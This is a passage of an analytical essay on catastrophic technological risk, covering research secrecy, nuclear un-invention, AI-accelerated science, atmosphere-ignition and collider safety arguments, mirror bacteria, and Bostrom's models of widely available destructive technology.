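The calculation assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently, but in the case of the carbon measurement, several groups underestimated carbon. Soviet physicists did not at first take it seriously as a moderator, and the British followed the French in preferring deuterium. Keeping the carbon result secret gained years, but Pegram could not have known that it would. Someone deciding whether to withhold a result seldom knows how close competitors are, or whether they are heading in the wrong direction.

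In his 2019 paper, Bostrom identifies a further problem for anyone in Szilard's position. Few colleagues will agree to keep a discovery quiet unless they are told why it is dangerous, but telling them spreads the dangerous idea. Szilard, for example, had to describe the bomb in his letter to Joliot, even though he wanted nobody to build it.

### Lions and lambs

Von Neumann distrusted bans because he thought nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs", meaning the harmful techniques from the useful ones. In the 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he added that the parts of technology and its underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would prevent the dangerous parts from developing.

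As evidence, he pointed to attempts to keep secret military science separate from open science. He wrote that such attempts succeed only for a time, "lasting perhaps half a decade". He thought a division between useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within ten years.

The fission case supports his claim that the techniques are closely related. A physicist who wanted cheap electricity and one who wanted a bomb both needed to know how many neutrons fission releases, and a reactor that generates power also makes plutonium.

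Von Neumann's estimate that secrecy lasts about five years is rougher. Scientists in several countries discovered within months of each other that a reactor was possible, a much shorter gap than five years. Engineering details can stay out of public view for longer. The role of fusion in the hydrogen bomb was common knowledge from the 1950s, but detailed conjectures about the design did not appear in an American magazine until 1979. MacKenzie recounts that the US Department of Energy went to court to stop publication, failed, and came close to officially confirming the conjectures by trying. Several governments had long had hydrogen bombs by then, so the design stayed secret longest from people who could not have used it. Five years seems a fair guess for how long one capable state can keep a working technology from another. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United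 States, and Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, reports that it would have needed only another year or two without spies.

Von Neumann offered his estimate as a reason to give up on inhibiting technology. Clancy disagrees, arguing that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close.

### Whether people can un-invent a technology

"We can invent but we cannot un-invent," Bostrom writes. But he allows one exception in the same paper, since technological regress could close a vulnerability that an invention had opened.

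MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that even the ability to build nuclear weapons could be lost. Textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and personal contact and cannot fully write down, much like the skill of riding a bicycle. This knowledge disappears if the people who have it die without training successors.

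Their evidence includes how badly the founders of Los Alamos underestimated the work. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle of the bomb and most of the nuclear physics it depended on. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought the theoretical problems needed about three experienced men and as many younger ones. The first building plans were for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that nobody had expected to be hard.

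The two authors also point to countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists were excellent and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq bought much of its equipment and still needed time to learn how to run it.

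MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers, who used programs of up to a million lines on the fastest computers in the world but insisted that the programs could not replace human judgment. The designers considered a prediction of a bomb's explosive power "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured result. Only a few dozen people in the United States had full experience of the work, and many were retiring. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped for a generation, nuclear weapons would be un-invented in an important but qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention.

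The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks. War had devastated the Soviet Union, which had to build a plutonium industry almost from nothing, and Britain's program was much smaller than America's. Some of the delay came from shortages of material and money, not of skill. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with a long list of other things a new nuclear state needs, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power and institutions that can run a large project.

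People who set out to rebuild the bomb would also know that it works, whereas in 1942 a government had to spend enormous sums on a weapon that might fail. Bostrom notes that once something has been shown to be possible, somebody is more likely to succeed in repeating it. A later government would also have decades of published physics and far better computers. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

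So the saying is right about the physics but overstates how permanent the ability to use it is. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, with disarmament becoming harder to reverse as a state takes apart the whole network of materials, skills, institutions and meanings that supports its weapons.

Such a loss of skill would protect the world only if it happened in every nuclear state, since one active laboratory could train a new generation. It is also much less likely where the same skills have peaceful uses. Warhead design has few, but biologists use DNA synthesis every day, so they will keep the skill even though some of its uses are dangerous.

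### What changes if research speeds up

Fission took about six and a half years to go from a laboratory result to a test explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would happen if AI did much of the research and a century of progress took only a decade. They calculate that at ten times the historical speed, the first atomic test would come around 200 days after the discovery of fission (the actual dates give closer to 240), and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

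Their argument rests on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. An example with invented numbers shows why the effect could arrive suddenly. If human effort starts at 100 units and grows by 4 percent a year, while AI effort starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold each year, the total is 101 at the start, 114 after one year, 208 after two and 1,112 after three.

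Institutions would not speed up to match rapid progress, because people can't think or learn much faster and legislatures, courts and regulators have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to ordinary technological change in a world where everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that rapid progress would force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions with too little time, but they do not claim that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

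The strongest objection is that much research cannot go faster simply because there is more thinking. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that has to run at the old speed, such as waiting for an experiment, and let everything else run *k* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

If *f* is 20 percent and *k* is 100, the project goes less than five times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires the slow part to take less than a tenth of the original time. Los Alamos had many of the best physicists alive and still spent much of its effort on casting metals, molding explosives and running tests.

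MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this objection. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and drug development and particle physics much less. AI might also choose better experiments or run more of them at once, which would reduce *f*. The size of that reduction is uncertain and probably varies widely between fields.

The evidence they give for rapid growth mostly concerns AI itself. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and they estimate that better methods bring the effective rate to more than 30-fold. Neither figure measures the pace of discovery in other sciences. The weakness that Anthropic's models found in new encryption standards is more direct evidence, because it is a discovery with obvious potential for harm. But it is a single case from mathematics, which doesn't depend on laboratory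 work. It therefore fits their prediction of uneven acceleration better than it fits a century of progress in every field within a decade.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements over whether advanced AI will transform society depend largely on assumptions about how technology has changed in the past, which technical expertise alone cannot settle. This is a good reason to distrust any exact forecast of how fast change will come, including a forecast that little will change.

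An acceleration of less than tenfold could still cause trouble. American physicists took about 17 months to agree on what to publish, counting from Szilard's first conversation with Fermi about fission to Breit's censorship plan. They agreed only when France was falling. At three times the speed, the discoveries of those 17 months would have arrived in under six.

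## Accidents under conditions that have never existed before

A technology can destroy the people who develop it even if none of them wants to do harm or is in a hurry. Bostrom calls this a Type-0 vulnerability, a hidden risk that even well-coordinated developers would run by mistake.

Bostrom thinks the risk of such an accident is usually negligible. He makes an exception for technologies that disturb nature in a new way or create unprecedented conditions, where past experience is a poor guide. We can estimate how often dams burst or germs escape from laboratories by counting past cases. After *n* independent trials without an accident, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of an accident per trial is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.3 percent after a thousand trials. Before the first trial there is no such bound, so confidence in safety has to come from theory.

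A small experiment could also cause damage far beyond the laboratory if it started a self-sustaining process, such as a chain reaction or a growing population of organisms. Such a process can spread through whatever suitable material surrounds it, whereas a gas explosion stops when the gas runs out.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The explosion would be hotter than anything in the earth's history. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough to make its nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. The physicists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapor.

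Robert Oppenheimer took the train east to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that they decided only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, also worked on the question. He recalled in a Scientific American interview, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by July 1945, when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test.

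The fullest surviving version of the argument is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would produce energy in a mass of hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy, because a reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the gas loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays when they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the gas.

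Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as often as their physical size would allow. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was smallest at very high temperatures. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's minimum of "only about 1.6". According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs much larger than those then being considered could reach such temperatures. In a large enough volume of hot air, collisions between electrons and light would carry away additional energy, which would widen the margin.

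A factor of 1.6 meant that gains only 60 percent larger would have used up the margin. But it applied to unattainable temperatures and pessimistic assumptions, so the real margin was much wider. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, remembered that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered. The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. A bomb also heats the air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature few nuclei have enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion.

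The fear persisted after Trinity because the weapons became much more powerful. Scientists worried about underwater tests, where the surrounding material is denser and contains more hydrogen, and they considered whether oxygen in the sea might fuse. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton bomb of 1961 set off no such reaction. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium as seawater contains, and a 20-million-megaton bomb as the trigger.

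The physicists were right, but in 1945 they had a good argument and no direct measurement. Wiescher said in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that the early testers "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were". He also described a reaction they had missed in nitrogen, the gas they had studied so carefully. Neutrons from the bombs turned nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon, which entered living things all over the world. This did far less harm than igniting the atmosphere would have.

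In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. The 1946 report contains no such probability. If Compton did set this limit, it was not very strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

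### Castle Bravo

American scientists made a mistake on a much simpler problem than the atmosphere one when they predicted the yield of Castle Bravo, a test on March 1, 1954, of an early hydrogen bomb that used lithium as fuel. They predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb released 15, about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima explosion.

Lithium has two common isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 supplied more energy than lithium-6 did. The blast wrecked much of the test equipment. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

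Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, classify this as a failure of the model, not of the underlying theory. The physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough, but they left an important one out of their model. The case is uncomfortable because the scientists were among the best in the world, worked in one of the most exact sciences, and knew that a mistake could be very serious.

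Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the Trinity one, and his imaginary disaster "Castle Bravissimo" starts from that thought. The comparison shows that competent people can overlook a decisive reaction, but not that they were equally likely to do so in both cases. The Castle Bravo team wanted a best estimate of the yield, whereas the atmosphere report exaggerated every danger its writers could think of. Still, conservative assumptions about known reactions don't protect against a reaction nobody has considered.

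### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Bostrom's clearest example of a Type-0 vulnerability comes from particle physics. Colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together, which concentrates a great deal of energy in a tiny space. Before two large machines started up, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, some people feared that the collisions might do one of these things:

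- create a microscopic black hole that would gradually swallow the earth;
- create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter;
- trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of the new state expands at almost the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.

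Physicists answer all of these by pointing to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with much more energy than any collider can produce. Piet Hut and Martin Rees made this argument about vacuum decay in 1983. In the 3/*n* rule, *n* is enormous here, because such collisions have happened far more often in nature than they ever will in laboratories.

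However, the natural collisions have to resemble the artificial ones in the relevant respects. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through. When two beams meet head-on in a collider, their products can be left almost at rest, with more time to do damage. A 1999 analysis for RHIC therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. The analysis used the number of stellar explosions that astronomers see to put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

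Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a gap in part of the reasoning. The earth's long history is much weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay typically wiped out a region of space every 10,000 years, the few people still alive would all find that their planet had survived.

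The gap is narrower for black holes and strangelets. Human survival doesn't depend on Mars or Neptune, and astronomers would still detect the gravity of a planet that had collapsed. No planet in the solar system has collapsed in 4.6 billion years. The survival of very old stars is similar evidence. This check doesn't work for vacuum decay, because its bubble would travel at the speed of light and destroy observers before they could detect it.

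For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that a catastrophe strikes any given region once in *τ* years on average. The chance that the region survives for a time *t* is then

e^(−*t*/*τ*)

If *τ* were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as to last 9.1 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early, and the earth would be unusual. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven safety report suggested that nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do. Dividing one in a billion by a thousand gives an upper limit of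 one in a trillion on the annual risk from accelerators.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent rejected this conclusion in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If a catastrophe can destroy a planet only after it has formed, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive for the next five billion years, so we can't infer the danger from its formation date. The argument works only for catastrophes that would also have stopped the planet from forming, such as vacuum decay but not a wandering black hole. Kent was responding to a short version of the paper in *Nature*. The longer version includes thanks to him for finding loopholes and uses the earth's age only for vacuum decay, so his objection largely no longer applies.

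Two of Kent's other objections still matter. The factor of a thousand depends on assumptions that physicists find likely but haven't proved. On more cautious assumptions, the factor falls to ten and the limit rises to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Kent also denied that 10⁻¹² is "reassuringly small". Among about 6 billion people, a risk of that size means 0.006 expected deaths a year, which most safety regulators would ignore, so his objection depends heavily on how much weight we give future generations.

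### When the argument for safety may be wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the LHC would cause a disaster. Such a number is credible only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and the chance of a mistake in that reasoning is certainly far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

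Ord and his two colleagues put this into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument contains a serious flaw. We cannot get the overall probability, P(X), from the report alone, because no calculation in it can fully account for the report's own errors.

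Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand too. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, a thousand times the report's own figure. Even if the report had put the risk at 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of error.

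The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If a report gives a 10 percent chance of a factory fire, adding one in a million makes no practical difference. The correction becomes important when the calculated probability is very small and the possible loss is huge.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in 1 or 2 percent of cases. The strangelet analysis for RHIC needed about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error, far more than the 2 in a billion probability that the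 analysis was supposed to establish.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. That was a failure of theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, which was a mistake in calculation. The formula for all of them together is

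P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

This assumes that arithmetic mistakes are independent of the other two. If each factor were 99.9 percent, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

Ord's group then applied the formula to the LHC. Destroying the earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster, P(X), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality were flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume such a low value without a substantial argument for it. They stressed that the numbers were illustrations, and concluded that the safety assessment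 should not end with the existing report.

Defenders of the collider can reply that P(X|not A) may itself be tiny. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Most flaws are harmless, and the universe would have to be very peculiar for a modest collision to destroy a planet. The effect on the example is large. Here the report's own figure is again one in a billion, and the chance of a flawed argument is one in a thousand:

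| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

In the bottom row the report's figure is almost exactly right.

This reply seems mostly right about colliders. RHIC's safety case did contain a flaw, and Tegmark and Bostrom's attempt to repair it still put the risk very low. The LHC has made high-energy collisions since 2010 without disaster, although by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this record is weaker evidence than it looks. But P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, is a judgment about unknown physics, and nobody can measure it. Anyone who claims a total risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ has to believe that this chance is almost as small, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

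More arguments can reduce the remaining risk if they don't share the same weakness. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes created at the LHC would not be dangerous, and all three would have to be wrong for the danger to be real. They first argued that any microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. If one were stable instead, it would be dangerous only if it could lose its electric charge, and established physics suggests that it couldn't. If it could, cosmic rays would already have created such black holes inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, and the black holes would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

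A common objection is that the formula would make even dropping a pencil seem dangerous, since nobody can completely rule out that it will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with catastrophe, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. They accept that their own paper may be wrong. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in the example rises a hundredfold, from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

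### What physicists think about vacuum decay

The cosmic-ray argument covers only experiments that resemble something in nature, so it would not apply to a future machine that created conditions beyond anything in the natural universe. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked physicists whether any technology, however advanced, could trigger vacuum decay. They identified 105 researchers with suitable expertise and received 20 replies.

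The researchers first asked how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable, meaning that it looks stable but could drop to a lower energy. Few respondents answered near the average of 45.6 percent, except those who chose 50 percent, often to say that nobody knows. Seven answered between 0 and 10 percent and another seven between 70 and 95 percent. Most respondents agreed that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, predicts a metastable vacuum, but they disagreed about whether to trust that theory at energies far beyond any experiment.

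The next question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make the vacuum decay, assuming it is metastable. Eleven of the 20 said there was no chance. Several reasoned that the very hot, dense early universe would already have triggered the decay if anything could. Five others put the probability between 90 and 100 percent, because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. They mentioned artificial black holes and accelerators the size of the sun.

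The paper gives the average answer to this question as 18.8 percent, which does not fit its description of the replies. Five answers of at least 90 percent, one of 50 and one of 10 would put the average of 20 answers above 25 percent even if everyone else had said zero. Even a correct average would be of little use, because most people answered either "impossible" or "almost certain".

The sample is too small and self-selected to represent physicists in general. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared journalists would use the results to attack existing colliders, and the survey team suspects the same worry led some respondents to give lower figures. The team states that its results have no bearing on the safety of current or planned machines. The survey does show that specialists do not agree about conditions that have no precedent in nature. Any real danger of this kind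 probably lies far in the future.

### Mirror bacteria

The cosmic-ray argument has no equivalent for mirror bacteria because, as far as anyone knows, no mirror organism has ever lived on Earth. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have these molecules reversed. Its internal chemistry should work just as well as an ordinary bacterium's, but its molecules would fit badly with those of other living things.

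That poor fit could be dangerous because immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules. They also cut up foreign proteins and use the pieces to prepare a stronger response, but the enzymes that do the cutting work poorly on mirror proteins. An infection might therefore grow with much less resistance than usual in people, animals and plants. Outside the body, viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest one. A mirror population that found enough food could then spread with few natural checks.

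Adamala and colleagues (2024) published this warning in *Science* as *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. The 38 scientists included experts in synthetic biology, immunology and ecology. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that engineered safeguards against escape did not justify proceeding. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They did not warn against individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

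Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working toward a mirror cell but gave up the project. She and others in the field had begun out of scientific curiosity and for possible medical uses, with no enemy in mind. If nobody had recognized the danger, even a perfectly coordinated scientific community might well have gone ahead, and mirror bacteria would then have been a good example of a Type-0 vulnerability. Now that the risk is public, a future release would more likely come from recklessness or malice than from bad luck.

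Some scientists object to the warning or to the restrictions that might follow. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, thought the threat was too distant to justify a ban, which he compared to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argues that a remote possibility of mirror life shouldn't hold back useful research on mirror molecules. Mirror organisms might also struggle to grow in the wild, because most nutrients there have the wrong handedness for them. Some simple nutrients have no handedness, but nobody knows whether they would support rapid growth in competition with ordinary bacteria.

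This uncertainty is a reason for caution in making the organism, because the only direct test of how it would behave in the wild would be to release it. Not making it also seems to sacrifice little, since most of the medical benefits that researchers expect would come from mirror molecules, and chemists can make many of these without a living cell.

Scientific and advisory bodies have mostly sided with the warning, though their statements are not legally binding. In February 2025 many participants at a conference at Asilomar in California supported a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Later that year the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. In January 2026 the Bulletin of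 the Atomic Scientists discussed mirror life in the statement that accompanied its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe.

The harder disagreement is about where research should stop. Some large mirror-image molecular machines would help drug makers but also remove an obstacle to building a complete mirror cell. Researchers debated possible limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. An early limit would rule out some useful chemistry, while a limit just short of a living cell would leave very little work for anyone who ignored it and tried to make one.

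## When more people can obtain destructive means

People can understand a dangerous technology perfectly and still use it to kill. The danger depends on what governments decide while only a few of them can build the technology, but once almost anyone can build it, the danger depends on the most destructive people in the population.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 Szilard read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the chain reaction. Bostrom begins his "easy nukes" thought experiment at this point by imagining that anyone could have released the energy of the atom by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

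Even if Szilard had kept quiet, other physicists would have had the same idea, and before long an inventive student could have worked it out. The American government might have banned nuclear physics, but it would have had to close university physics departments without explaining why, and the students it sent home would have tried to guess the reason. Removing the materials would have been no easier, because civilization depends on metal, and broken glass would have remained for years after a ban on glass.

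In Bostrom's scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities and live under strict surveillance without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns when people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

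Bostrom calls this danger a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the few people willing to cause mass destruction (the "apocalyptic residual") would be extremely likely to devastate civilization.

The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilization. If anybody could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilization would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, although a rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous. But if they could use that year to make a germ that would kill billions after a single release, civilization would be vulnerable, because only one group would have to succeed.

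Some simple arithmetic shows the same relation, with Bostrom's threshold for devastation set at about 1.2 billion deaths.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |

Fewer attacks might be enough, since losing a few dozen major cities could wreck the world economy long before deaths reached a billion.

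### How the number of capable people affects the risk

Let *N* be the number of people able to carry out an attack and *p* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year. Then

expected attempts per year = *N* × *p*

and the chance of at least one attempt in a year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p* is one in a million. This is a convenient round number, and nobody has measured the real one.

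| Capable people | Expected attempts per year | Chance of an attempt in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody in this example becomes more violent. The risk grows only because progress in knowledge gives more people the ability to attack.

Bostrom also uses the figure of one in a million, but as a share of the population rather than a yearly rate. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, most of whom would still be alive the following year. Turning the share into a value for *p* would require knowing how often such people act.

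The formula assumes that everyone decides independently, but real attackers copy one another, join groups and react to the same events. Suppose that in half of all years *p* is zero and in the other half, perhaps because of a violent new ideology, it is two in a million. With a million capable people, the average is still one attempt a year, but the chance of at least one in any given year drops from 63 to 43 percent because the attempts cluster in the bad years. Clustered attacks could do more harm than the same number spread out if they overwhelmed hospitals or police.

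Attempts can also fail. If only one in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a successful attack each year would be about 1 percent with a million capable people. The historical evidence is mostly about this success rate, and it is more reassuring than the table.

### Why fewer would-be attackers might not help much

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be mass murderers would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, rather than by half.

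His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, the actual number may be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed for devastation is therefore just as uncertain. Halving the number of potential attackers helps only if it brings them below the number needed.

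Suppose there are 8,000 attackers, and the number needed to cause devastation could be anywhere from 8 to 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the attackers to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. That interval covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range (the base-10 logarithm of 2). Since there are three such ranges, this is about 10 percent of the possibilities. If the uncertainty covered six tenfold ranges, the same interval would cover about 5 percent.

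This reasoning applies to a technology that is already widely available. While few people can use it and attempts are rare, halving *p* roughly halves the risk. With 1,000 capable people and *p* at one in a million, it cuts the yearly chance of an attempt from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. Bostrom accepts something close to this. A new biological technique might at first require specialists in a particular type of laboratory, and closer screening of job applicants could then reduce the danger noticeably for a few years.

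### Sotos's model of civilization lifetimes

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, applied the same model to whole civilizations. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), he asked whether widely available biotechnology could explain why astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere.

He assumes that *E* individuals or groups can each end civilization, that each does so with probability *P* per year, and that they act independently. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is then

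(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

Setting this to one half gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future genetic technique, he counted the scientists who had published on genetic methods between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, roughly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. These counts are a rough measure of how many people might be able to use a dangerous technique if somebody discovered one. He doesn't claim that these people could end civilization today.

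With *E* at 180,000, the median survival time is about 4 years if *P* is one in a million, 39 years if it is one in ten million, and 385 years if it is one in a hundred million. Sotos concludes that human civilization can expect to last decades to centuries. This estimate depends almost entirely on *P*, for which he has no data. If the number of capable people grows by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

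The model pessimistically assumes that every attack works and that the first one ends civilization. It leaves out failed attacks, which would probably frighten governments into better precautions. The obvious objection is that people would develop defenses against any weapon long before centuries had passed. Sotos replies that one dangerous technique might follow another, each needing its own defense. A vaccine also has to be tested, produced and delivered to perhaps billions of people before the disease reaches them. This reply is reasonable for a surprise attack, but it doesn't justify holding *E* and *P* constant for hundreds of years.

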